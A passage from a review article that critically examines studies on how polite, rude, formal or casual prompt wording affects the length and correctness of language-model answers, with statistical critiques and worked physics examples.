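An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how small a difference must be to count as unimportant, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Xia set margins of 3 percentage points for the accuracy of the diagnosis and 0.05 for the similarity of the answers. To measure similarity, Xia divided the number of word units that two answers share by the number that appear in either of them:

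J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Similarity was measured over words in English and over pairs of neighbouring characters in Chinese. Three answers to the same Chinese record had an average similarity of 0.64, even at temperature 0. This run-to-run variation was the baseline. If register had no effect, an answer to the neutral record and an answer to the polite one should be about as similar as two answers to the neutral record.

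Similarity was lower by 0.015 for the polite register (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.026), and the largest difference was 0.016, for the anxious register. All five intervals lay within the margin, but three of them (polite, anxious and dialectal) excluded zero, so these registers probably changed the wording a little. The test supports the conclusion that the change was small, which is weaker than Xia's claim that it looks like random fluctuation.

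The accuracy of the five strongest models varied by less than 3 points across the six registers. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was right in 97.9 to 99.1 percent of the Chinese cases. But for five combinations of model and register, all involving GPT-6.2 Sol or Qwen4-Max, the confidence interval extended beyond the equivalence margin, so the study did not strictly establish equivalence for them. Xia also compared Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to the neutral and poorly educated versions of each case. The wording of the main diagnosis changed in 22 of the 400 cases, and only in details.

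Xia calls the similarity measure semantic, but it measures only shared words, so two answers that recommend different drugs in otherwise identical sentences would score as almost the same. The margin of 0.05 is also hard to interpret. Xia set it at about three times the width of the confidence interval for the average run-to-run similarity. That width depends on how precisely the study measured the average and doesn't indicate how large a difference would matter to a patient.

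Singh, Deka and Chennareddy found the opposite in smaller models in *Same Illness, Different Voice* (July 2026). They had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money worries and one by family and tradition. All 12 open models they tested, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, were less accurate on the patients' versions, by 9.6 points on average.

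Register may not be the cause. The patients' versions were more than twice as long, most of them added relevant medical details, and the model wrote them at a temperature of 0.90 instead of 0.25. In 84 retellings, the model also included the entire original case, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower. Missing facts can't explain that loss, but the added story could have distracted the models being tested. Singh and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity to these particular retellings.

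The difficulty of the cases could help explain why the two studies disagree. Xia's cases were all common conditions with complete information, and the five strongest models diagnosed more than nine in ten correctly, so a change of register was unlikely to cause many errors. The models in the July study were right only 64 percent of the time, even when given the clinician's version.

Xia's result therefore applies only partly to science questions. It suggests that the best current models will usually answer a familiar question correctly when it has one right answer, however the asker phrases it. It is weaker evidence about open requests such as "explain the conservation of momentum", where many different answers are correct and the model chooses whether to include a derivation or an example of a collision. Xia's prompt specified the parts of the answer in advance: a diagnosis, alternatives,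 next steps and warning signs. The polite phrases were also part of the patient's account in a record, and none of them gave the model a title or a role. Xia adds that register may matter more in a conversation, where it can affect what the system asks next.

### What a sound test needs

A better test of forms of address would specify in advance a few comparisons and a margin below which a difference counts as unimportant. It would also need many more answers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of answers that mention a term, an experimenter needs about 385 answers in each condition. Correcting for 104 comparisons raises this to about 920. The baseline should get the most answers because every title is compared with it. With thirteen titles, the most efficient split gives the baseline √13, or about 3.6, times as many answers as each title.

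The order of the prompts also matters. Sato gives the dates of his experiment but not the order in which he ran the conditions. If he collected all the *sensei* answers on one day and all the *-chan* answers on another, any change in the service between those days would look like an effect of the title. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) report such changes in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They gave one version of GPT-4o the same question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours for almost three months, and attributed about 20 percent of the variance in its average score to daily and weekly rhythms.

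Their evidence for the rhythms is weak, though. They tested nearly 90 frequencies at the 5 percent level and found six peaks, when chance alone would produce about four. Their figures also imply that the ten-answer averages had a variance of about 0.0069. Random sampling alone would produce a variance of about 0.0068 (0.26²/10, because single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26). Experimenters can still easily guard against changes over time by running all the conditions in random order within each round and spreading the rounds over at least a week, which is the timing Tschisgale and Wulff recommend.

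The prompts should vary respect and role independently to separate their effects. "Sensei" could appear with both a polite and a blunt verb, and both verbs could also appear without a title. A condition with the model's name but no title would show how much of the change comes from naming the model at all. Testing several physics questions, each in more than one wording, would show whether an effect extends beyond a single sentence about momentum.

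Finally, people who know the physics should read the answers without seeing the prompts. For each idea, such as the condition that outside forces cancel, they would record whether the answer includes it, however it is worded, and whether the statement is true. Two readers should score some of the same answers independently to measure how closely their judgements agree. Keyword counts could then extend the analysis to thousands of answers, if they match the readers' judgements equally well for formal and plain language.

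## How polite and blunt wording change the length and detail of an answer

An answer's length is easy to measure and limits how much content it can have. Thirty words are enough to state the conservation of momentum, but deriving it and working through a collision takes a few hundred. However, a longer answer may just give the same physics in more words.

In Sato's experiment with Japanese titles, no title changed the average answer length by more than 5 percent. Some studies that varied the wording of the request report much larger differences, up to 44 percent, but in several of them the polite and blunt prompts also asked for different things.

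### Broad and focused answers in Japanese

In late October 2024, Sato's *The Impact of Question Styles on Response Characteristics in Dialogue* compared how ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+ and Gemini Advanced answered polite and direct questions about AI that generates images. Each dialogue had three questions. Claude played both a polite questioner, who apologised for the trouble and gave thanks, and a direct one, who used neither honorifics nor polite verb endings. Sato copied the messages back and forth by hand.

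He reports that all four models gave broad answers to polite questions, setting out the context before narrowing to the topic. Their answers to direct questions were focused, starting with the main point and adding detail as needed. He suggests that the models treat courtesy as a sign that the user wants a thorough explanation.

The evidence for this is thin. Sato seems to have run one dialogue for each style and model, for a total of 8 dialogues and 24 answers. He gives no word counts, scoring scheme or statistical test. With only one dialogue per condition, readers can't distinguish an effect of style from run-to-run variation.

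The two questioners also asked for different things. Sato prints both dialogues in which Claude answered. Both questioners opened by asking for the basic mechanism, but the polite one also asked for an overview of how text becomes an image. The topics then diverged, because Claude wrote each new question in response to the previous answer. The polite questioner went on to ask about training data and bias, while the direct one asked how well prompts control the image and then for a comparison of three image generators. An answer about bias will cover more of the social context than a product comparison, however politely the user asks.

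Only the first answers in the two dialogues are roughly comparable, and they don't fit Sato's description. Both begin with the same main point, that modern image generators mostly use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. In the English version, the answer to the direct question is slightly longer (about 310 words, compared with 270). It names more of the system's components, but only the answer to the polite question includes an equation.

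### How much information the extra words add

In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) tried to count the information in the answers as well as the words. They started with 30 typed conversations between people following a recipe and a cooking assistant secretly operated by a human. They identified four styles in the users' phrasing. The most common was "hyperefficient", with 16 users, while one user was "hyperpolite". They also used Culpeper's categories to add an impolite style, which no user had shown.

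One language model then played the user and another played the assistant in 18,000 conversations, 200 for each combination of style, recipe and assistant model. The assistants were DeepSeek 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, small models whose weights anyone can download. Some questions were about science, such as how scoring a duck's skin affects the way its fat melts.

A model also counted the "nuggets" in the answers, meaning distinct pieces of useful information. Its counts agreed with human coders' counts about as well as the coders agreed with each other (correlations of 0.70 and 0.73). The table averages the results over the three assistants.

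| Simulated user | Typical behaviour | Words per recipe step | Nuggets per recipe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-seeking | many questions, some courtesy | 68 | 2.15 |
| Hyperpolite | many questions, frequent thanks and praise | 64 | 2.02 |
| Impolite | commands, criticism, insults | 58 | 1.82 |
| Polite and engaged | regular thanks, "please", some questions | 47 | 1.86 |
| Hyperefficient | "next", few questions, little courtesy | 39 | 1.64 |

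The longer replies contained more information, but not in proportion to their length. Engagement-seeking users received 76 percent more words than hyperefficient ones but only 31 percent more nuggets. Beyond 50 to 100 words, further text often added less than half a nugget.

Answer length did not track politeness, either. Impolite users received 23 percent more words than polite and engaged ones, with about the same number of nuggets. One summary in the paper says impolite users received shorter replies, but the detailed results show longer ones for all three assistants. The abstract also says impolite prompts yielded up to 48 percent fewer nuggets per watt-hour, but the underlying figures for DeepSeek, 1.33 and 1.98, work out to 33 percent fewer.

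Much of the pattern may come from how many questions the users asked. The figures are totals for a recipe step, and a simulated user could ask up to two questions per step. Engagement-seeking and hyperpolite users ask a lot, while hyperefficient users often just type "next". The totals don't show how politeness alone changes the answer to a single question. A nugget count also doesn't measure whether the information is true.

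### Rude prompts that also ask for short answers

In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) placed seven tone prefixes before the same 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, including physics and chemistry. Four models answered the whole set ten times in each tone. The researchers always told the models to show their reasoning step by step before choosing a letter, so most of an answer's length came from its reasoning.

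Accuracy varied by less than 3 percentage points within each model, but answer length varied much more. The table lists the average number of tokens per answer and any instructions in each prefix about how to answer.

| Tone | Instruction in the prefix | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | share "your insight" | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
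| Very polite | "kindly help me" | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | evaluate the question "carefully" | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | provide "the single letter" | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | no "extra text", answer "immediately" | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | no "useless commentary", answer "right now" | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | answer "instantly" | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

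The largest gap in answer length is 44.3 percent, between Flash Lite's averages for polite and neutral prompts. Kumar and Dobariya calculate this gap as a share of the longer average, so the polite prefix made the answers 80 percent longer than the neutral ones. GPT-4o's gap is 23.2 percent, between the sycophantic and rude prefixes.

Kumar thinks that rude and threatening language draws shorter responses and that polite or sycophantic language draws longer ones, according to an email quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. But the rude prefix begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is also an instruction to be brief. The neutral prefix includes such an instruction too, though it is not hostile. Kumar and Dobariya made the prefixes similar in length but did not keep their instructions the same.

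Answer length tracked whether the prefix asked for a short answer more closely than it tracked rudeness. The neutral, rude and very rude prefixes ask for a short answer, and the three courteous ones do not. In all four models, each prefix that asks for a short answer drew shorter answers on average than any courteous prefix. Ruder wording sometimes drew longer answers. GPT-4o wrote 17 percent more after the very rude prefix, which opens with "Are you completely stupid?", than after the rude one, and Flash Lite wrote 35 percent more after the rude prefix than after the neutral one. Tone may still have some effect, because the courteous prefixes differ from the other three in both tone and instructions.

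A few extremely long answers could also have shaped the Gemini models' averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average lengths for repeated runs of the same prompts fall into groups about 100 to 120 tokens apart. One extra answer of roughly 60,000 tokens in a set of 570 would cause a jump of that size. If such answers are the reason, two of them would account for the whole gap between the tones with this model's shortest and longest average answers, and nine would account for Flash Lite's. Flash Lite gave the same accuracy and average length in all ten runs, so repeating the test added no information about it. GPT-4o's averages for the same tone usually stayed within about 20 tokens of each other, so they are better evidence that the prefixes changed the typical answer.

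### Two science answers, short and long

Flash Lite answered 25 questions correctly after the neutral prefix but incorrectly after the rude one. Its overall scores imply that it did the reverse on about 8. Kumar and Dobariya print several of the 25 pairs of answers, and two of them show how differently longer answers can turn out.

The first question was about the shape of thionyl chloride, a molecule with a sulfur atom bonded to one oxygen and two chlorine atoms. After the rude prefix, the model wrote 430 tokens and concluded that the molecule is flat. After the neutral prefix, it wrote 1,280 tokens. It first reached the same wrong conclusion, but then rechecked the electrons and found a pair on the sulfur atom that takes no part in the bonds, which the shorter answer had left out. This pair pushes the bonds out of the plane, so the molecule is a pyramid.

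In the second question, a cannon on a truck moving forward at 5 metres per second fires a ball at 50, and the task is to find the angle that sends the ball farthest. After the rude prefix, the model treated the truck's speed as irrelevant and gave the textbook answer of 45°, in 435 tokens. After the neutral prefix, it compared the distances and answered 49°, which matches the test's key, in 10,358 tokens. Kumar and Dobariya treat the longer answer as the more careful one.

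The key, however, appears to be wrong. Without air resistance, a ball that lands at the height from which it started travels a distance of

R(θ) = (2v sin θ / g) × (u + v cos θ),

where v is the speed at which the ball leaves the cannon, u is the speed of the truck and g is 9.8 m/s². The best angle is about 47°, which was not among the options. At 45° the ball goes 291.18 metres, and at 49° it goes 291.12. The key probably says 49° because the ball then leaves at almost exactly 45° as seen from the ground, but a steeper shot also gains less speed from the truck. The long answer set up the right equation and then made an arithmetic error in the distance for 49°. The short one chose the best available option for a bad reason. Neither the score nor the length reflects the quality of the physics in this case.

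### Asking for brevity without being rude

An instruction to be brief can shorten answers considerably without being rude. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions, some of them about science, with just the letter and a one-sentence explanation. The median answer of large models fell from 197 to 78 tokens (60 percent), while small models shortened theirs by only 15 percent. In *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), an instruction alone cut the output of three small models by an average of 45 percent, from 17.5 percent for Mistral-7B to 68.4 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. Some of the shortened answers in that paper left out items requested in the prompt.

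A request for brevity could therefore account for a gap as large as the one in GPT-4o's answers. But these studies used other models and other wording, so they can't show how much of that gap the request caused. To measure that, an experimenter would have to combine each tone with each instruction, including polite prompts that ask for a short answer ("Please explain this, and kindly keep it short") and rude prompts that set no limit on length ("Explain this, you idiot").

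In *Does Being Rude to AI Work?*, Bennett (2026) compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. He reports that much of the apparent saving from rude prompts disappeared once he separated tone from instructions to keep answers short. One would expect this from the wording of Kumar and Dobariya's prefixes, but researchers still need to test it in a controlled study, since Bennett's report is a company blog post from his employer, Arize, which sells software for testing AI systems.

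### Removing only the courtesy

In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) found instead that prompts without courtesy drew slightly longer answers. Despite the paper's title, they took the prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free service, rather than from company records.

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label each prompt as polite or not and then rewrite it in the other tone, changing as little else as possible. For example, "Can you please find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder?" became "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder." They kept the 15,961 pairs whose lengths differed by at most five tokens and sent both versions to GPT-4 Turbo at temperature 0.

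Answers averaged 495.7 tokens for prompts without courtesy and 483.4 for prompts with it. Adjusting for prompt length made the difference 14.4 tokens, or about 3 percent. With so many pairs, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But individual answers varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 290 tokens, and politeness and prompt length together explained less than 1 percent of that variation.

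Rewriting may have contributed to the difference. Only about 21 percent of the original prompts were polite, so in the other 79 percent of pairs the polite version was the model's rewrite. If the model also corrected the user's grammar, the effect of clearer wording would look like an effect of politeness. Alavi and colleagues found such corrections in pairs they excluded for differing too much in length, and they report similar results with those pairs included.

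They also asked 401 people to rate answers to 20 of the pairs. Ratings averaged 5.26 out of 7 for polite prompts and 5.37 for the others, which was not a significant difference. The raters saw no technical topics, however, so their ratings provide little evidence about scientific explanations.

The two studies found opposite effects because they compared different things. Alavi and colleagues removed a "please" or a "could you" and left the model free to decide how much to write. Kumar and Dobariya's rude prefix added contempt and a ban on extra text. Such a ban can halve the length of an answer, which would easily hide a 3 percent increase from the missing courtesy. One study also used everyday requests, while the other used multiple-choice exam questions.

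For questions like Sato's about momentum, the difference may be smaller still. Alavi and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each type of task and found a difference of about 21 tokens for requests to write a text but only about 4 for requests for information. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two types differ. Even so, 4 tokens is about three words, too few for another derivation or example.

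## Whether tone changes the correctness of answers to science questions

Researchers who study tone and correctness mostly use multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark thousands of answers by comparing each letter with a key. The score is how often a model picks the right option under each wording. Multiple-choice questions can also reveal some of the errors that make an explanation wrong. For example, Sato found that GPT-3.5 confused momentum with energy in its answers, and a question about what two lumps of clay conserve when they collide and stick together would probably reveal the same error.

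A multiple-choice answer shows little about what else an explanation would contain. A model can choose "momentum" even if it couldn't explain that momentum is conserved only when outside forces cancel, and the format doesn't test whether it would derive the law, mention vectors or give an example.

### Large swings that cancel

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a prompt, one beginning "Please answer the following question" and the other "I order you to answer the following question." GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered each of the 198 biology, physics and chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times under each version, at temperature 0. Experts with a doctorate in the right field answer about 65 percent of these questions correctly, while skilled people from other fields answer 34 percent correctly, even with half an hour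 per question and access to the web.

The wording sometimes greatly affected accuracy on individual questions. GPT-4o's share of correct answers differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. If the 100 runs are independent, the standard error of such a difference is at most 7 points, so chance can't explain these gaps. Of the 20 large differences that Meincke and colleagues list, 17 would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 198 questions.

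Yet the swings nearly cancel. Added together, those 20 differences would move GPT-4o's average over the whole set by only 0.4 points. Four invented questions show how this happens:

| Question | Correct in 100 runs, "Please" | Correct in 100 runs, "I order you" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| B | 81 | 20 | −61 |
| C | 22 | 85 | +63 |
| D | 59 | 57 | −2 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 0 |

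Testing only question B would suggest that politeness makes a right answer four times as likely, while testing only question C would suggest the reverse. On questions like these, the model probably assigns nearly equal probability to two options, so a small change in the prompt favors the right option on some questions and the wrong one on others. On question A, one option is much more probable than the others, so the same change has no effect.

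Meincke and colleagues report significant differences on individual questions under all their prompts, so any change of wording, not just a change in politeness, might affect whether a model answers a question correctly. A user cannot exploit these differences without knowing in advance which wording suits which question.

Across the whole question set, Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. Of the six comparisons between "Please" and "I order you", one showed a significant difference, with GPT-4o mini getting 6.6 percentage points more of the questions right in at least 51 runs when the prompt said "Please". By the same measure, GPT-4o did 4.0 points better with "I order you". The confidence interval for that difference runs from 0 to 8 points, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

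An instruction about the form of the answer affected correctness more than tone did. Without the instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1. On the same measure, the strictest one used, the polite and commanding versions differed by at most 1.5 points. Meincke and colleagues' web summary, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), prints the instruction in both the polite and commanding versions, but those versions' scores are much closer to the scores of the prompt without it.

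### The fifty-question result and its repetition

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025) reported that GPT-4o's average score on multiple-choice questions rose steadily as the tone of the prompt went from very polite to very rude. Dobariya and Kumar had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 questions in mathematics, science and history, along with the answer key. They then put prefixes in five tones before each question and told GPT-4o to reply with only a letter. GPT-4o answered the set ten times in each tone.

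In February 2026, Dobariya and Kumar put the same 50 questions to GPT-4o again. The steady rise did not reappear in the results, which they published in May in a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026).

| Tone | Example of a prefix | October 2025 paper | February 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" | 80.8% | 82.2% |
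| Polite | "Please answer the following question:" | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | none | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:" | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4.0 points in the first test of GPT-4o to 0.4 in the second. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first test (p = 0.002) but significantly better in the second (p = 0.02). Dobariya and Kumar now attribute most of GPT-4o's differences to noise. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two tests, but in that case the original pattern was specific to one version of GPT-4o and is weak evidence about rudeness in general.

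Even the rudest prompts opened with a standard instruction that included the words "Please answer this multiple-choice question", so a polite request came before the insult.

### Why ten runs do not replace more questions

Dobariya and Kumar tested significance for GPT-4o by comparing the average scores of ten runs. Such a test shows whether a difference would probably appear again if the same model answered the same questions, but not whether it would hold for other questions, as a general claim about tone requires.

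Suppose an experimenter asks N questions R times in each of two tones. The difference between the two average scores then has a standard error of

SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/R) / N],

where τ measures how much the effect of tone varies from question to question and σ how much single answers vary from run to run. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. If tone typically shifts the chance of a right answer by 20 points, up on some questions and down on others, τ is 0.2. With 50 questions the standard error is then at least 2.8 points, however many runs there are. With 570 questions the minimum is 0.8.

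The original gain of 4 points amounts to two questions out of 50. GPT-4o's scores within each tone varied by 2 to 4 points, so most of its answers were probably stable. If tone changed just two answers, and each was equally likely to change for better or worse, the scores for the two tones would differ by 4 points half the time.

On a set of 50 questions, a difference between tones can be due to chance even when repeated runs agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the clearest example, because all ten of its runs gave the same results. It scored 92 percent with very rude prompts and 84 percent with neutral ones, a difference of four questions. If only four questions changed result, and each was equally likely to favor either tone, all four would favor the same tone one time in eight. When Dobariya and Kumar moved to 570 questions, very rude prompts scored 3.9 percentage points lower than neutral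 ones.

The other two models in the rerun, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano, scored at least 97 percent on the 50 questions in every tone. A test this easy leaves almost no room for an effect to show, so the result is weak support for Dobariya and Kumar's suggestion that more advanced models are unaffected by tone.

### 570 questions and a new set of prefixes

The larger test in the May paper used ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added two tones, sycophantic and threatening. Kumar and Dobariya tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions with new prefixes in their July study, which was mainly about answer length. The table shows the tones with the lowest and highest average scores in each test.

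| Model | May 2026: lowest | May 2026: highest | Range | July 2026: lowest | July 2026: highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | threatening, 79.3% | neutral, 81.3% | 2.1 | neutral, 87.8% | rude, 89.0% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | neutral, 89.4% | threatening, 90.7% | 1.3 | rude, 87.7% | neutral, 90.1% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | threatening, 71.2% | neutral, 82.4% | 11.1 | polite, 86.2% | very rude, 87.0% | 0.8 |
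| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | sycophantic, 60.5% | polite, 73.0% | 12.5 | rude, 85.3% | neutral, 88.3% | 3.0 |

The best evidence of a real effect in the May test comes from Flash Lite. Because its runs were identical, Dobariya and Kumar compared its answers question by question, which is the right way to test a claim about tone. Flattery lowered the model's accuracy by 10.4 points compared with no prefix, a net loss of 59 correct answers. Threats lowered it by 6.7 points and insults by 3.9, and all three drops remained significant after correction. A few sentences before a question can clearly lower this model's accuracy when it has to reply with a letter.

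GPT-5-nano did worst after threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." A refusal to answer would count as a wrong answer, and the paper doesn't report refusals separately, so some of the drop may come from refusals rather than mistakes about science.

The smaller ranges of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are much weaker evidence, although Dobariya and Kumar find them significant across the ten runs. Gemini's range of 1.3 points equals seven or eight questions. If tone changed the outcome on 30 questions, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, a difference of at least eight questions (a split of 19 to 11) would occur about one time in five. Dobariya and Kumar also report a significant tone effect in 39 of the 57 subjects, with high school physics among the most sensitive. Scores in the most sensitive subjects varied by 18 to 23 points, or about two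 questions out of ten. They acknowledge that ten questions per subject are too few.

In July the two large ranges shrank to 0.8 and 3.0 points, and the order of the tones changed. GPT-4o did best with neutral prompts in May and worst with them in July, while the reverse was true for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-nano did worst with threats in May and second best with them in July.

The new prefixes may not be the reason, because Kumar and Dobariya also changed several other things. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, set the temperature to 0 where the service allowed it and switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning. Writing out the reasoning probably mattered most. Flash Lite's scores rose from 61–73 percent to 85–88 percent. A model that writes out its reasoning can correct a bad first guess before it answers, as Flash Lite did with the shape of thionyl chloride.

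Flash Lite's remaining gap is between neutral and rude prompts. The model did better on 25 questions with the neutral prefix and on about 8 with the rude one. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 220 tries. But this gap is the largest among 21 pairs of tones, and it narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for that many comparisons. The rude prefix also told the model not to add extra text, so even a real gap might not be due to rudeness.

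Few people use the more extreme of these tones with a model. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, classed 81.5 percent of users as blunt, meaning that they gave commands without softening them. Another 11.6 percent were neutral, 5.6 percent polite, 0.9 percent rude and 0.4 percent deferential. Most users therefore choose between a plain request and one with a "please". In the May test, the polite prefixes changed the four models' scores by between −1.3 and +2.1 points compared with no prefix.

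### Science and humanities questions

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used more questions per subject and compared science with the humanities. The 431 science questions covered anatomy, astronomy and college biology, and the 1,015 humanities questions covered US history, philosophy and professional law. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout answered each question ten times with no prefix, with a very polite one and with a very rude one. Cai and colleagues took the prefixes from the October 2025 study and again asked for only a letter as the answer. They calculated confidence intervals across questions, which avoids the problem with the ten runs.

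None of the 27 comparisons within a single science subject was significant. The table shows the results of pooling the three subjects in each field. A positive figure means the model did better with the very polite prefix than with the very rude one.

| Model | Science, difference in points (95% interval) | Humanities, difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +1.39 (0.09 to 2.69) | +0.53 (−0.50 to 1.55) |
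| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.16 (−0.19 to 2.51) | +0.30 (−0.86 to 1.45) |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.39 (−1.24 to 2.02) | +1.44 (0.31 to 2.58) |

The abstract reports significant effects only in humanities tasks, but GPT-4o mini's pooled science result is also significant. That result could easily be chance, since the difference is about six questions and it is the only significant one among nine pooled science comparisons. The science intervals are more informative, because for all three models they exclude an advantage for rude prompts of even 1.3 points, far less than the 4 points in the October 2025 study. All three intervals would also fit within the 3-point margin that Xia used for medical diagnoses.

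In the humanities, the clearest effect was in philosophy, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each scored about 3 points higher with no prefix than with the very rude one. GPT-4o mini also scored 2.1 points lower with the very polite prefix than with none. The data don't establish Cai and colleagues' suggestion that tone matters more where questions call for interpretation, because they had more than twice as many humanities questions and could detect smaller effects there. Compared with no prefix, the very rude one lowered GPT-4o mini's score slightly more in science (1.4 points) than in the humanities (1.1). Some estimates for single subjects also lie well away from the centre of their confidence intervals, which suggests errors in the table.

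In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for emotional wording. They put a sentence expressing anger, fear, happiness or another emotion before questions from six tests, and Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly scored close to what they scored without it. Scores changed least on school mathematics and medical exam questions and varied more on questions about social situations. On the medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had only a modestly larger effect than "I am angry".

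### Formal, slangy and spoken questions

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, looked at whole answers instead of letters. They tested ChatInvent, an assistant that chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca use to design molecules and plan how to make them. A language model rewrote 20 requests at four levels of formality. One request was for a molecule's representation in SMARTS, a notation for chemical patterns. The very formal version began "Could you please provide the SMARTS representation for", and the slangy version began "whats the smarts for". Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged 70 of the answers for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant kept to its role.

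Formality had no consistent effect on scores once the nine failed runs, out of 70, were excluded. Three of the four measures were then at their maximum at every level of formality, and completeness varied between 0.67 and 0.77 in no consistent order. With the failed runs included, the most formal requests scored lowest on all four measures. Five of the failed runs reached a limit of 25 steps, and four of those five came from the same request at different levels of formality. A content filter blocked the other four failed runs.

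Granqvist and colleagues conclude that no strong evidence shows an effect, but with only 9 to 15 requests left at each level, their test could have missed a fairly large one. They treat the failures as unrelated to phrasing, which is plausible for the step limit but less certain for the filter, because filtering depends on the words of the request. Completeness measures how much of the required information an answer includes, so it at least reflects the content of an explanation more closely than a multiple-choice score does.

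Casual phrasing reduced accuracy more clearly in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a small model rewrite test questions as people might speak them, in a casual version and a formal one. The casual version contained fillers such as "um", false starts and self-corrections, and was about two-thirds longer than the original. The formal version resembled a prepared talk. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered both versions.

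| Task | Accuracy on the original | Change, casual speech | Change, formal speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 71.8% | −5.7 | −2.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 69.9% | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Multiple-choice science and mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | 32.6% | −1.6 | −1.7 |

Hu and colleagues infer that phrasing matters mainly when a model has to construct its answer rather than select one. If so, multiple-choice tests could understate the effect of phrasing on explanations. However, part of the contrast between science and arithmetic comes from the difficulty of the science questions, because a model that gets only a third of them right has fewer correct answers to lose. Casual speech reduced the number of correct answers by about 5 percent in science and 8 percent in arithmetic.

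The losses are also weak evidence about the effects of respect or familiarity. Deleting the "ums" from the casual version did not restore accuracy, so the rearranged and wordier phrasing seems to have caused most of the loss. The rewriting could also have changed the meaning of some questions, but the losses stayed much the same when Hu and colleagues left those questions out. Letting one model, Qwen3-8B, reason before answering arithmetic questions reduced its loss from casual speech only slightly, from 6.4 to 5.5 points. Hu and colleagues caution that the figures don't apply to much stronger commercial models.

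### Models from the second half of 2026

As of early December 2026, no published test seems to have compared polite and rude wording on science questions using models released since July. The closest evidence on correctness is Xia's study of patient records, in which GPT-6.2 Astra diagnosed common illnesses about equally well in all six registers, though none of them was rude. A test on science would need harder questions than the fifty in the "Mind Your Tone" studies, because two of the older models got nearly all of those right.

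Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested politeness on decision models, a recent kind of system that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, for example to sort customer enquiries or legal clauses. On Jev, the model he studied most closely, polite wording, an assigned persona and capital letters each changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Showing Jev similar examples with the correct labels raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

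Bodner repeated the test of politeness and personas on seven other decision models, including one that OpenAI built on gpt-6-luna. Four also stayed within 2 points. One failed to process most of its requests. The results for the other two were inconclusive, and he stresses that this is not evidence for or against an effect.

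## What differs between languages

Most research on tone and correctness uses English questions, and its results may not carry over to other languages. Two studies compared languages directly. Yin and colleagues tested English, Chinese and Japanese in 2024, and Mehta and colleagues tested English, Hindi and Spanish in 2026. Both concluded that the best way to phrase a prompt depends on the language. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because it is hard to write prompts that are equally polite in two languages.

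### Why equally polite prompts are hard to write

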